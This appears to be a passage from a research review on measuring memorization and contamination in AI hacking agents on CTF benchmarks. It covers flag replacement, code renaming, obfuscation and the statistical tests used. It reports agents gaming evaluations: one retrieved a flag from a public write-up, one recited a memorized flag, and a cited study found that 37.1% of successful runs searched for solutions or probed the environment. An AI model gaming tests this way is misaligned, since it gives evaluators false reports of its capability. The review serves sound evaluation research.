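The new problems were therefore about as hard as the old ones, or slightly easier, but some models scored up to 8 points lower on them. Scores dropped for the Phi and Mistral families at almost every model size, while those of the leading models of the time hardly dropped at all.

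*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range of scores on the variants. New numbers lowered scores more than new names did. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation, and also hypothesized that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

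Later work found that difficulty and noise could account for much of this. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a reanalysis on the conference blog ICLR Blogposts, points out that some variants used larger numbers than the originals. In a template about toys, the original total was 62, but the variants used totals between 100 and 500. The reanalysis estimated that, with perfect reasoning, Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of that problem's sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% of the time with ranges that included the original numbers. This gap of 4.5 points is close to the model's actual fall of 5.9 points across the benchmark, although one template isn't enough to show that the others were also harder. For Llama 3 8B the gap was only 0.8 points, so D depends on the model as well as on the change.

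The same reanalysis found that only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models with a method that accounts for each variant sharing a template with its original. They found significant changes in 8. They also confirmed that the variants as a whole contained larger numbers, and when they adjusted for this, 4 of the 8 changes were no longer significant. Memory is no longer needed to explain those four changes, though some effect may remain. For two of the eight models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. All the models they tested are small by current standards.

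GSM-Symbolic's largest falls in score came from adding a sentence that was meant to be irrelevant to the answer. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and two newer models, with new sentences because the originals are unpublished. At first the scores fell about as much, but many of the new sentences could reasonably affect the answer, such as a remark that three of a basketball player's shots had been reclassified as two-pointers. After a filter removed the ambiguous sentences, leaving 117 of 945, the falls shrank to between 0 and 2 points, and none was distinguishable from zero. A tester who adds a decoy function or a fake flag to a hacking challenge could make the same mistake, because a sensible player might follow the decoy too.

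### Estimating the change in difficulty

Rerunning the reference solution shows that a change hasn't broken a hacking challenge, but it is weak evidence about whether the challenge has become harder, because the solution is a script written by someone who already knew what to do. For example, giving functions meaningless names slows down a person who has to read the program but has no effect on the script's speed.

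Timing human players can measure a change in difficulty more directly. Each player would attempt only the old or the new version, assigned at random, because solving one gives an advantage on the other. This is expensive, and solving times vary so widely that a test with few players could easily miss a moderate change in difficulty.

Automatic tools that use no language model are a cheaper way to check whether a change made a challenge harder. Some can search for an input that a compiled program accepts, and they can't have memorized any write-ups. If such a tool takes ten times as long on the new version, the change has made the challenge harder to solve, at least by that method. But equal times don't show that the versions are equally hard for an agent, because misleading names could confuse an agent without affecting a tool that ignores names.

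The tester can also record how many tokens and tool calls the agent uses. An agent may solve both versions but need twice as many commands for the new one, and the score alone wouldn't show this. Even a semantics-preserving rewrite or a different compiler setting can raise the effort. The extra effort can also cause failures, since under Cybench's 15-step limit, an agent that solved the original in 13 steps will fail if the change adds three more. Effort by itself doesn't separate M from D, though, because an agent that has lost a remembered shortcut also has to work longer.

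To separate them, the tester can apply the same change to challenges the model can't have seen, such as private ones or ones published after its training cutoff. There is no memory to lose on these, so their fall consists of D and noise. Subtracting it from the fall on the published challenges gives

F(published) − F(unseen) = M + noise.

Economists call this comparison of published and unseen challenges a difference-in-differences. It assumes that the change makes both groups harder by the same amount, so the groups should resemble each other in category, age and style. If the published challenges are short scripts and the unseen ones are large programs, renaming every function may make the programs much harder to solve while barely affecting the scripts.

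*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) corrects for difficulty by using other models instead of other challenges. The method runs about 20 reference models on the original benchmark and on a changed one, then fits a curve that predicts a model's original score from its score on the changed version. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the changed version, from which the curve predicts 37% on the original. The model scores 72% on the original, so its score is estimated to be inflated by 35 points. The raw fall is only 12 points because the changed version is easier here.

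This method needs no unseen challenges, but it measures a model only relative to others. If the reference models have memorized the same answers, their scores fall too, and part of M appears in the curve as a change in difficulty. Dekoninck and colleagues accept this limitation because it makes false accusations less likely. For CTFs, it could hide most of the effect, since any web text used for training may include the same public write-ups.

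### A worked example

Suppose a tester changes 40 published challenges and 40 that the model can't have seen, then runs the agent once on the original version of each challenge and once on the changed version. In the invented results below, a challenge is "lost" if the agent solved only the original version and "gained" if it solved only the changed one.

| | Published | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Solved before the change | 32 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
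| Solved after the change | 24 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Lost | 9 | 4 |
| Gained | 1 | 1 |
| Fall | 20 points | 7.5 points |
| Exact McNemar p-value | 0.02 | 0.38 |

McNemar's test uses only the challenges whose result changed. If the alteration made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The result changed on ten published challenges, with nine losses and one gain. The probability of at most one head in ten tosses is (1 + 10)/1,024, and doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.021.

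The pairing makes the test more sensitive. If a tester treated the two versions as unrelated sets, with 32 of 40 solved in one and 24 of 40 in the other, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.09. The reanalysis on the ICLR blog had to use Fisher's test because it had no results for individual questions, which may be partly why it found fewer significant changes than Długosz and colleagues did.

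The fall on the published challenges is therefore probably not due to noise alone, but it could still have happened because the change made the challenges harder. To attribute it to memory, the tester has to test the difference between the published and unseen falls directly. It isn't enough that the published fall is significant and the unseen one isn't, because a p-value of 0.38 doesn't show that the unseen fall is zero.

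That difference is 20 − 7.5 = 12.5 points. For a group of n challenges, the variance of the fall is approximately

[(lost + gained) − (lost − gained)²/n] / n².

This gives (10 − 64/40)/1,600 = 0.00525 for the published group and (5 − 9/40)/1,600 = 0.00298 for the unseen one. The variances add up to 0.00823, so the standard error is √0.00823, or 9.1 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −5 to 30 points.

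The best estimate is that memory accounts for 12.5 of the 20 points, but the data are consistent with no effect of memory or with an effect of 30 points. The interval accounts only for random variation. If the change increased the difficulty of the published challenges more than that of the unseen ones, the estimate would be wrong by the resulting difference in scores, however narrow the interval.

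### More runs or more challenges

Running the agent several times on each version and averaging the results reduces the noise between runs, but not the variation between challenges, since the change lowers scores on some more than on others. The tester can separate these two sources of variation by running the agent twice on the unchanged challenges. If the results differed on about 4 of the 40 published challenges and 2 of the 40 unseen ones, about half the variance in the example would come from randomness between runs.

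The table assumes this split and keeps the estimate at 12.5 points.

| Challenges in each group | Runs of each version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | −5.3 to 30.3 |
| 40 | 5 | −1.3 to 26.3 |
| 40 | Unlimited | −0.1 to 25.1 |
| 80 | 1 | −0.1 to 25.1 |
| 80 | 5 | 2.8 to 22.2 |
| 160 | 1 | 3.6 to 21.4 |

With 40 challenges in each group, no number of repeats would make the interval exclude zero. If the true difference is 12.5 points and the tester runs each version once, the tester needs about 165 challenges per group for an 80% chance of an interval above zero. Published sets of that size exist, but that many suitable unseen challenges would be hard to find. Adding only published challenges still narrows the interval, to roughly 0 to 25 points with 200 published and 40 unseen.

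A tester can also make several changed versions of each challenge, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did with their templates, so that the average score depends less on any one choice of new names or constants. But 50 versions of one challenge aren't 50 independent challenges, because a model that misunderstands one version will probably misunderstand the rest. Długosz and colleagues and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* therefore compute their intervals by resampling whole templates instead of individual questions.

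### When the model solves nearly everything

A change has a less visible effect on scores close to 100%. Suppose a change cuts the odds of success on every challenge to a third of what they were. A model that solves 75% of a set, which is odds of 3 to 1, drops 25 points to 50%. The same change lowers the score of a model that solves 95%, or 19 to 1, by only 8.6 points, to 86.4%.

This ceiling effect can also distort a difference-in-differences. If a model solves 95% of the published challenges and 75% of the unseen ones, the change above gives a difference of −16.4 points even when M is zero. This would almost cancel a real memory effect of 16 points. Memorization makes the distortion more likely because it raises the published score. The tester can reduce the distortion by choosing unseen challenges with a similar starting score, or by comparing changes in odds instead of points.

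A meaningful fall in score is hard to detect on a small, easy set, because it has too few challenges and scores are too close to the ceiling. Opus 4.7 solved 25 of the 27 picoCTF challenges in Reveree. Even if it solved no new ones after a change, it would have to fail six that it had solved before McNemar's test gave a p-value below 5%. Harder challenges or a tighter limit on steps would move the score away from the ceiling. Token and tool call counts are also useful, because they can rise while the score stays the same.

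### Why a steady score doesn't rule out memory

A model that has memorized the method for solving a challenge such as Robust CBC may solve every changed version, because the method still works with new names and constants. A model may also have memorized the flag for a challenge it could have solved anyway. In both cases the score doesn't fall after the change, even though the model has seen the solution.

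Leading models did as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K, and Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations. Developers might have removed the GSM8K problems from the training data, or the models might have seen them and still learned to solve new ones. The researchers favored the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't fall, and the company seemed unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The Llemma models, whose training data are public, provide firmer evidence that this can happen. Their developers found a few GSM8K problems in the data, but the models scored about the same on GSM1k.

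A steady score after a change is good evidence that the score didn't depend on the details that changed, but weaker evidence that the model could find the method for itself. Dekoninck and colleagues distinguish contamination that disappears when the questions are reworded from contamination that persists until they are replaced with new ones. They trained some models on reworded copies of a benchmark, and expected those models to pass the rewording test but fail on new questions. The CTF equivalent of a new question is a new challenge that needs a different solution.

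### Whether later training can hide memory from these probes

Reinforcement learning weakened contamination detectors in experiments by Wang and colleagues, and it might also affect perturbation probes. Most of those detectors rely on the model giving different probabilities to its answers on questions it trained on and its answers on other questions. The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random training question above a random question the model hadn't trained on, so 50% is no better than guessing. The best detector's score fell from 89.1% to 80.1% after reinforcement learning on clean questions. Several others were close to 50% after 156 training steps.

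The researchers trace the effect mainly to clipping, a rule in common reinforcement learning methods that limits how far a single answer can change the model. A simpler method without clipping didn't hide the contamination, but adding clipping and a related correction to it did. The detectors also did little better than guessing when the researchers trained an advanced reasoning model on benchmark questions with worked solutions as a final step. The model became more confident on similar questions it had never seen, so they looked like the ones it had trained on.

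These results don't directly apply to perturbation probes on hacking challenges. Some of the ten detectors are also called perturbation-based, but they compare the probabilities of original and altered text, while the probes measure how often the model solves an altered task. A model can stop showing the difference in probabilities that these detectors look for and still depend on an old flag or constant, so its score would fall when that flag or constant changed. The inflated scores also remained after reinforcement learning, so a perturbation probe still has an effect to find.

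But a perturbation probe would miss the contamination if training had turned the memorized solutions into methods that also work on altered versions. The increased confidence on unseen questions suggests that this could happen, though a confident model can still be wrong. Researchers could test this by training a model on known write-ups, then measuring how much its score falls on altered challenges before and after reinforcement learning.

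## Replacing only the flag

The smallest change a tester can make to a published challenge is to replace only its flag. The program and its weakness stay the same, but an agent can no longer score by submitting a memorized flag. The work required depends on where the flag is stored.

### Putting in a new flag

On a live service, the flag usually sits in a file or an environment variable that an attacker can read only after breaking in. The tester edits that value and restarts the service. Some challenges require more than this. In Back to the Past, a Cybench web challenge that Milner and colleagues describe, the website exposes its Git directory, which records earlier versions of its files, and the player finds the flag in one of them. If the tester edits only the current files, an honest solver will still find the old flag, so the tester has to rebuild the Git history with the new flag.

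In a cryptography challenge, the tester has to encrypt the new flag and replace the old encrypted text with the result. Dynastic's cipher moves each letter forward by its position, counting from zero, so the new text CODE becomes CPFH.

The new flag also has to suit the cipher. Dynastic's program, which Honarvar and colleagues reprint, assumes capital letters. It would encrypt a lowercase f at the start of the message as L, which the published solution would decrypt as L. The program also leaves digits unencrypted. If the new flag were a random lowercase hexadecimal string, its digits would therefore be visible in the ciphertext and its letters would be ambiguous.

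Random text can remove a clue as well. A player who tries all 26 keys of a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same amount, recognizes the right one because the result reads as English. If the message is random, all 26 results look equally plausible. *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions*, by Burket, Chapman and colleagues, describes how picoCTF's 2014 contest avoided this. The server put the words "the secret passphrase is", without spaces, in front of each random flag before encrypting it.

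In reverse engineering challenges, the flag may be part of the program's checks. Suppose a program moves each letter of the player's input forward by one and compares the result with the stored text DPEF, so it accepts only CODE. To make it accept LOCK, the tester has to change the stored text to MPDL and rebuild the program. Using the same compiler settings and a flag of the same length helps keep the rest of the program unchanged.

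Finally, the tester has to update the grader and run the reference solution on every new version, because random values can cause rare faults. In one picoCTF challenge, a grader meant to remove formatting code also cut a final "t" or "d" off the submitted flag. This affected about one version in thirteen, and the organizers missed it when they tried a few versions by hand. In another challenge, called ZOR, the server encrypted the flag with a random key, and one of the 100 versions got the key 0, which left the flag readable. Running a reference solution would not have caught this fault, because the solution would still have recovered the flag. The organizers noticed it because that version received more than twice as many correct answers as wrong ones, while the others received about ten wrong answers for each correct one.

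### What the submissions show

An agent that solved a challenge only by reciting its flag will fail once the flag changes, which lowers the solve rate. This drop needs less correction for difficulty than most, especially on a live service where the tester has changed a single value, but it may be too small to detect. In the recall probe by Benkraouda and colleagues, Opus 4.7 could recite only 2 of the 27 picoCTF flags, so it would lose at most two solves if those flags changed.

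Submission of the old flag is more direct evidence. If that flag appears nowhere in the changed challenge and is too odd to guess, an agent that submits it must have obtained it from outside. Even a single submission is therefore informative, and the tester doesn't need a group of unseen challenges for comparison.

Stale flags can also reveal memorization that doesn't affect the score. Suppose an agent solves 30 of 40 challenges with their original flags and 27 of the same 40 with new ones. If it lost three challenges and gained none, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.25, so the drop could easily be chance. But suppose the agent also submitted the old flag on five challenges in the second round, then solved two of them properly after the grader rejected it. Those submissions are evidence of outside knowledge on all five challenges, including the two that count as solved in both rounds.

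To find these cases, the testing software has to record every submission and compare it with the old flag. Even then, the count is a minimum, because an agent may remember the old flag, notice that the decrypted text differs, and submit the decrypted text.

### Ruling out the web and leftover files

An agent can get an old flag from outside the challenge without having memorized it. Milner and colleagues describe two runs that the scorer counted as successes because the original flags were still valid. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the Back to the Past server, so it found the flag in a write-up in the organizers' public code repository. In the other, on an InterCode-CTF task, DeepSeek V4 Pro identified the program that should reveal the flag, then called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag in its own reasoning. If the testers had changed the flags, both agents would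 have submitted the old ones, but only DeepSeek's would have been evidence of memorization.

Models often look up answers when the rules and the test environment allow it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks with web access and no rule against cheating. In 37.1% of the successful runs, the model searched for published solutions or probed the test environment for answers. A tester who wants to attribute stale flags to memory therefore has to block the web or check each transcript for lookups.

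Blocking all internet access can interfere with legitimate work. CAISI found that agents mostly used the internet to install software, and that some consulted FactorDB, a database of factored numbers, for cryptography challenges. It now lets agents in its cyber tests install packages and visit a short list of approved sites. The tester still has to check what those sites contain, since a site that hosts software may also host write-ups of the challenges.

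The tester also has to search the challenge's own files for copies of the old flag, including encoded copies, old encrypted text and solution scripts. Running the reference solution won't reveal these copies, because it only checks that the intended route leads to the new flag. For instance, the configuration file that leaked a Cybench flag to CAISI's agents would still contain the old flag unless the tester updated it.

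A less obvious problem is an outdated checker. Some challenges in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* include a program that compares a hash (a fixed-length fingerprint) of the player's answer with a hash of the flag. An agent can't easily recover an unguessable flag from its hash. But if the tester forgets to update this program, the program will confirm an old flag that the agent remembers and reject the new one.

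### Copied flags at picoCTF 2014

Competition organizers used this method on human players before anyone needed it for AI. In most contests every team gets the same flag, so one team can copy another's. For 10 of the 66 challenges in picoCTF 2014, Burket and colleagues made 100 versions with different flags and assigned them to teams at random. The researchers counted it as flag sharing when a team submitted a flag that was wrong for its own version but right for another.

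Over 12 days, teams submitted 127,412 flags to these ten challenges, and 1,081 of them (0.84%) belonged to another version of the challenge. This percentage understates how common copying was, because most submissions were wrong. If repeated attempts by a team on the same challenge are counted once, there were 530 cases of copying and 16,604 correct solutions, or about 3 cases for every 100 solutions. About 14% of teams submitted a flag from another version at least once.

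The rate varied widely between challenges. The table shows five of the ten, with the cases per 100 solutions calculated from the published counts.

| Challenge | Teams that solved it | Sharing cases | Cases per 100 solutions | Cases where the team later solved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Comment | 2,952 | 3 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Tyrannosaurus Hex | 3,210 | 79 | 2.5 | 98.7% |
| Javascrypt | 1,719 | 124 | 7.2 | 75.0% |
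| Substitution | 1,677 | 165 | 9.8 | 69.1% |
| Repeated XOR | 182 | 56 | 30.8 | 25.0% |

Burket and colleagues suspect that teams copied most when a flag was easy to pass on and the challenge was hard enough to make copying worthwhile. The challenge No Comment was easy, and its flag ended in 40 hexadecimal digits, which are hard to repeat aloud. The flags for Substitution were titles of Disney songs.

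Across all ten challenges, the team later solved the problem in 68% of the sharing cases. An organizer who looked only at final results would have missed these cases, just as a tester who looks only at an agent's solve rate would miss that the agent submitted a stale flag before solving the challenge properly.

The flags also helped the organizers trace leaks. On November 1 a player began posting solution videos on YouTube, including one with the Javascrypt flag "flag_2238", and teams with other versions of the challenge soon submitted that flag in large numbers. For Repeated XOR, 47 of the 56 cases used a flag that had appeared on the programming forum Stack Overflow. Similarly, if the published write-ups of a challenge contain different flags, the flag an agent submits can show which write-up it came from.

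But some of the apparent copying may have been guessing. A player who tried several Disney songs could enter another team's answer without copying it. If every Javascrypt flag had four digits, about 1% of random four-digit guesses would have matched another version's flag. The method also missed copying between teams with the same version, though with 100 versions this would be rare. For tests of AI agents, both problems are a reason to use long random flags, at least in challenges where they don't affect the difficulty.

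### Fresh flags in tests of AI agents

Some developers now generate a new flag for every run. In *Mako*, Narisetty and Kore (2026) test a web-hacking agent built by their company, LaunchSafe, on a public set of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications from XBOW, a developer of hacking agents. Each time the testing software builds an application, it inserts a random flag of 32 hexadecimal digits. It then searches the raw output of the agent's tools for that exact string and ignores the agent's claims of success. There are 2¹²⁸ possible flags, so guessing the right one is practically impossible.

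Narisetty and Kore report that Mako obtained the new flag from all 104 applications. The company behind Mako is describing its own product and has withheld the code and the attacks, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Mako searches only for the new flag, so the result doesn't show whether the underlying model remembered any published flags.

CTF-Dojo also uses fresh flags, but only for the challenges that generate their flags at runtime. It restarts the environment for those challenges with a new random seed on each attempt, to make the training data more varied, not to detect memorization. The other challenges keep their published flags. *VAST* (2026), a system for building multi-step hacking tests, similarly draws new identifiers and tokens at every reset.

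No published study appears to count how often AI agents submit stale flags, though one may exist. Benkraouda and colleagues came close to measuring this with two probes, but they changed only the names and descriptions of challenges, so an agent that recalled the old flag would still have scored. A tester could give the same challenges new flags and see whether Opus 4.7 submits the two old flags it recited.

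The closest result comes from programming. *DS-1000* (2022), a benchmark of data-science problems, includes an experiment on well-known exercises in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. Solutions to these exercises appear thousands of times on the code-hosting site GitHub. The researchers changed the task in some problems without making them harder, for example by replacing "max" with "min". In 36% of cases, the code-writing model Codex-002 still gave the answer to the original problem.

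This suggests that a model can repeat a memorized answer even when the question has changed. But the figure doesn't apply to hacking agents, because Codex-002 is an old model and an agent can run commands and see that the challenge contains a different flag. A wrong programming answer is also more ambiguous than an old flag, because a model might write "max" through careless reading but wouldn't produce an old random flag that way.

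### What a new flag leaves in place

A new flag doesn't stop an agent from reusing a memorized script or sequence of steps. If the agent solves the changed version of Dynastic, for example, the tester knows that it processed the new message but not whether it worked out the method itself.

Mako is an example, although the stored knowledge is in its tools instead of the model's memory. Narisetty and Kore say that their tests make memorized results impossible, which is true of the flags. But when the agent failed, the system studied the failed run, built or improved a tool, and tried the same application again with another new flag. About 50 of its roughly 180 tools were new or improved during the campaign. Mako failed to break one application, then broke it in two steps after the system had built a suitable tool. Narisetty and Kore acknowledge that some tools contain knowledge specific to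 the test applications, and that they have not yet shown how well these tools work on unfamiliar ones.

CTF-Dojo measured how much a known method can help without the flag. It matched 252 of 8,361 collected write-ups to 150 of its challenges, removed the flags, and put the write-ups in the prompts of models attempting those challenges. The hints raised the success rate by up to 64% in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 25% to 41%. A model that relies on memory may recall a write-up less completely than one that has it in the prompt, so the benefit in an ordinary test could be smaller, but replacing the flag would not reduce it.

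## Renaming and rewriting source code

Familiar names and code in a challenge's files could help an agent recall a published solution. A tester can remove these cues by renaming or rewriting parts of the program without changing what it does. Honarvar and colleagues built a tool, Evolve-CTF, to do this and used it to test 13 model configurations.

### The changes that Evolve-CTF makes

Evolve-CTF works on challenges written in Python. It can make seven changes:

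- Renaming gives every variable, function and class in the program a new name. The new names are either strings of programming terms or random characters from several languages. In Dynastic, the function to_identity_map might become something like bufferQueueParse.
- Inserted loops never run, but this is hard to see. A simple example would be a loop that repeats while n × n is less than zero. The code inside may use the challenge's own variable names, which makes it look relevant.
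- Inserted conditionals are blocks of code with a condition that is never true. The tool may also wrap working code in an error handler.
- Inserted functions do nothing useful, and some have names similar to those of the real functions around them.
- Inserted comments are either ordinary English remarks about programming or meaningless strings.
- The combined change inserts all four kinds of material, but less of each, so that the program ends up about as long as it would with one kind.
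- Obfuscation uses an outside tool, PyObfuscator, which renames everything, removes the built-in documentation, encrypts the text strings and compresses the result. An agent that opens the file can't read the program until it has unpacked it.

A version can contain one of the four kinds of inserted material, the combination, or none, which makes six options. Each option comes with or without renaming and with or without obfuscation, so a challenge has 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions, including the original. Honarvar and colleagues arrange the versions in a tree where each differs from its parent by one change, so comparing the two shows the effect of that change.

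Renaming and rewriting the source code can only remove help that depends on recognizing the code. All 24 versions of Dynastic use the same cipher, so the encrypted message in output.txt stays the same. An agent that remembers the solving script can run it on that message without opening source.py.

### The experiment

Honarvar and colleagues began with 38 challenges that have Python solutions, 18 from Cybench and 20 from InterCode-CTF. They kept only those that leading models could already solve reliably, because making a challenge harder would show nothing if models already failed it. This left 2 from Cybench and 19 from InterCode. They dropped five InterCode challenges that had deliberate syntax errors in their files or problems with their reference solutions, which the tool needs to check each new version. The final 16 were 14 challenges from InterCode and two from Cybench, Dynastic and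 the RSA challenge Primary Knowledge.

The 13 configurations covered nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and some models ran with two reasoning settings. Each configuration attempted each version five times, for a total of 1,040 attempts per change (16 × 13 × 5) and almost 25,000 overall. An attempt failed if the agent submitted three wrong flags or used 200,000 tokens. InterCode challenges also had a limit of 50 messages.

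The table shows solve rates with the original names and with new ones. The last column gives the odds of success with new names divided by the odds with the original names, so 1 would mean that renaming had no effect.

| Other change to the program | Original names | New names | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 97.3% | 0.74 |
| Inserted comments | 97.0% | 96.1% | 0.76 |
| Inserted conditionals | 95.1% | 91.0% | 0.52 |
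| Inserted functions | 94.3% | 89.4% | 0.51 |
| Inserted loops | 88.5% | 81.2% | 0.56 |
| All four combined | 64.0% | 55.7% | 0.71 |
| Obfuscation | 28.4% | 27.1% | 0.94 |

### What the small effect of renaming shows

Renaming alone reduced the number of solves by about 7 in 1,040, which is within chance variation. It also increased the agents' tool calls by only 2%, from 4,440 on the original challenges to 4,535 on the renamed ones. If the agents had been using familiar names to recall a shortcut, they should have needed noticeably more calls without those names. This is good evidence that they didn't rely on names to solve these challenges.

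But a ceiling effect may have hidden part of the drop caused by renaming. Renaming lowered the success rate by 8.3 points when the program also contained the combined insertions, compared with 0.7 points when it didn't. In both cases, it reduced the odds of success by between a quarter and a third. The success rate is lower with new names in every row, although most of the differences are small compared with their uncertainty.

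The original names probably help an agent tell the real code from the inserted code. This could be because the names are readable or because the model has seen them before, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Renaming the code before obfuscating it makes almost no difference, which fits either explanation because PyObfuscator replaces all the names anyway.

Renaming also leaves many familiar words in the program, because the program would stop working if the tool changed the names of Python's built-in functions or imported library functions. The solution to one InterCode challenge is to replace a call to exec with a call to print, and the solution to another is to disable a call to sys.exit. An agent that remembers either instruction can still follow it after renaming. Honarvar and colleagues describe a run in which DeepSeek V3.2 was given a renamed version of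 Primary Knowledge with all four kinds of insertion. It searched the file for bytes_to_long, a conversion function that many cryptography challenges use, and read the lines around it.

Honarvar and colleagues used the benchmarks' default prompts and do not describe changing the flags, titles or task descriptions. An agent that had memorized a flag and could recall it from the title or description would therefore have scored on all 24 versions.

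The obfuscated versions give a rough check on how often agents recited flags. Three of the 16 challenges only require the agent to run a script, and agents solved these almost every time, however the code was changed. If we count those three as always solved, the 28.4% overall solve rate with obfuscation means that agents solved about 12% of their attempts on the other 13. On the hardest version, which combined inserted conditionals with obfuscation, the overall rate was 22.9%, or about 5% on those 13. So, at least on average across the models, agents can't have recited a flag from the title or description in more than about 5% of those attempts. This is consistent with Reveree's recall probe, in which Opus 4.7 recited few flags. The estimate excludes cases where an agent would recall a flag only after reading the familiar code, because obfuscation hides that code.

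### Why the larger falls don't isolate memory

The combined insertions lowered the solve rate from 98.0% to 64.0%, and the number of tool calls rose to 8,776, almost twice as many as on the originals. Much of the extra work was searching. Agents used the text-search command grep 1,786 times, compared with at most 26 times on the original challenges.

Across the whole experiment, 97.9% of failures happened because the agent reached the token limit, and only 1.1% because it submitted three wrong flags. Honarvar and colleagues conclude that the changes mostly made the challenges take more work and rarely led the models to a wrong answer. They suggest repeating the experiment with a higher token limit, which would show how much of the fall came from the limit.

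We would expect this pattern if the new versions were simply harder to read, but also if the changes kept the models from using a shortcut they remembered. We can't tell from this study which explanation is right, because it included no challenges that the models couldn't have seen.

Obfuscation caused a larger fall without greatly increasing the number of tool calls. The agents that succeeded usually noticed that the program was compressed and wrote a script to unpack it. In one failed run, DeepSeek's unpacking script contained a syntax error, and the agent tried several other approaches before getting the script right. By then it had too few tokens left to solve the challenge. Even an agent that has seen the original program has to unpack the compressed version, unless it remembers enough to solve the challenge without reading it.

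Keeping only the challenges that models had solved could have favored memorized ones. The models used for this selection solved 19 of the 20 InterCode challenges but only 2 of the 18 from Cybench. InterCode is easier, but it also comes from picoCTF, whose flags the models in Reveree recalled more often. If the selection did favor memorized challenges, the solve rates on the originals would partly reflect memory, and the small effect of renaming would show only that this memory doesn't depend on names.

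Changes of this kind don't always lower scores. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* compares fixed challenges with versions that vary the port numbers, file paths and flags and add distractor code. With four attempts at each challenge, Qwen3-Coder solved 211 of the varied challenges at least once and 169 of the fixed ones. DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved 217 of the varied challenges and 156 of the fixed ones. If these models had depended heavily on memorized details, their scores should have fallen. But the experiment combined all the changes, and distractor code seems unlikely to help an agent, so the increase may have another cause.

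### Renaming in large codebases

CTF programs are often short enough to read in full, but the agents in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) had to search whole software projects, and renaming hurt their performance far more. The tasks come from CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities in open-source software. The agent receives the code and has to write an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one.

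The table gives the success rates of GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, after six standard changes.

| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 63.3% |
| Reformatting | 66.7% |
| Replacing if-else with switch statements | 65.0% |
| Removing comments | 58.3% |
| Inserting dead code | 53.3% |
| Replacing loops with recursive functions | 31.6% |
| Renaming | 23.3% |

The percentages are consistent with 60 runs per row. With that many runs, the 10-point drop for dead code could be due to chance, but the 40-point drop for renaming is much too large to be chance.

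The difference from Evolve-CTF is partly due to the size of the code. An agent uses names to decide which files to open in a large project, but it can read all of a short script. The kind of name also matters, because a misleading name can do more harm than a meaningless one, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the effect partly to confusing names.

*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) also distinguishes renaming from scrambling. If a program contains the two instructions "total = price + tax" and "print total", consistent renaming swaps each name for the same new name everywhere, which might give "tax = total + price" and "print tax". This is confusing, but the program still prints the sum. Scrambling picks a new name at every occurrence, which might give "price = tax + tax" and "print total". This removes the link between the calculation and the printed value,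 so the agent may score lower only because it lacks information it needs.

Zhu and colleagues also let the agent rewrite the changed code before looking for the vulnerability. When they told it which change they had made, it recovered an average of 25.9 points on the standard changes. The agent can invent sensible names but cannot reliably restore the original ones, so this suggests that much of the fall came from the code being harder to read rather than from the agent no longer recognizing it. The evidence is indirect, because the average covers more than renaming and some of the invented names will match the originals.

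The study focuses on a different set of changes, based on how developers revise real software, such as moving repeated code into a shared function. The agent's success rate averaged 36.8% when one of these changes was applied, and rewriting the code first recovered only 3.5 percentage points. The failures also differed from those in Evolve-CTF. In a sample of 109 failed runs, the agent used up its budget in only 20%, and in the rest it submitted an input that didn't trigger the vulnerability. Raising the budget from $2 to $8 per task brought the average success rate on six of the changes to about 42%, still well below the 63.3% on the original code.

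Some of the drops in performance could happen without any loss of memory. Zhu and colleagues ran the agent on neighboring versions from the projects' histories that contained the same vulnerability, and its result often switched between success and failure from one version to the next. In the networking library Mongoose, it found a vulnerability in one version but missed it in the next, where two function calls were in separate files. Both versions are public, so the model could have trained on both. Some of the switches are probably due to chance.

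In a small experiment on four tasks, the researchers compared some code changes with their opposites. The agent solved the original code in 50% of runs. Moving repeated code into shared functions lowered this to 41.7%, while copying shared functions back into the places that used them lowered it to 8.3%. In three other pairs of opposite changes, the agent also scored below 50% after either change. Added complexity doesn't easily explain these drops, because a change and its opposite can't both make the code more complicated in the same way.

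Memory of the original code could explain the drop in performance, but so could the way the researchers chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved in their original form. The model will have solved some of these because the code's layout happened to suit it, and it will do worse on average with any other layout, even if it has memorized nothing. Evolve-CTF's selection could have the same effect. A tester can avoid this by selecting tasks the model solves in one rewritten version, then comparing its results on the original and a second rewritten version.

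### Vulnerabilities that the models had not seen

Vulnerabilities that became public after the models' release give a better measure of how much rewriting itself lowers scores. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collects 40 of these from real JavaScript applications that average about 37,000 lines of code. Its aim is to protect software from attackers who use AI, but its experiment also shows how far rewriting can lower scores when the model has no memory of the vulnerability. The models may still have been trained on earlier versions of the applications.

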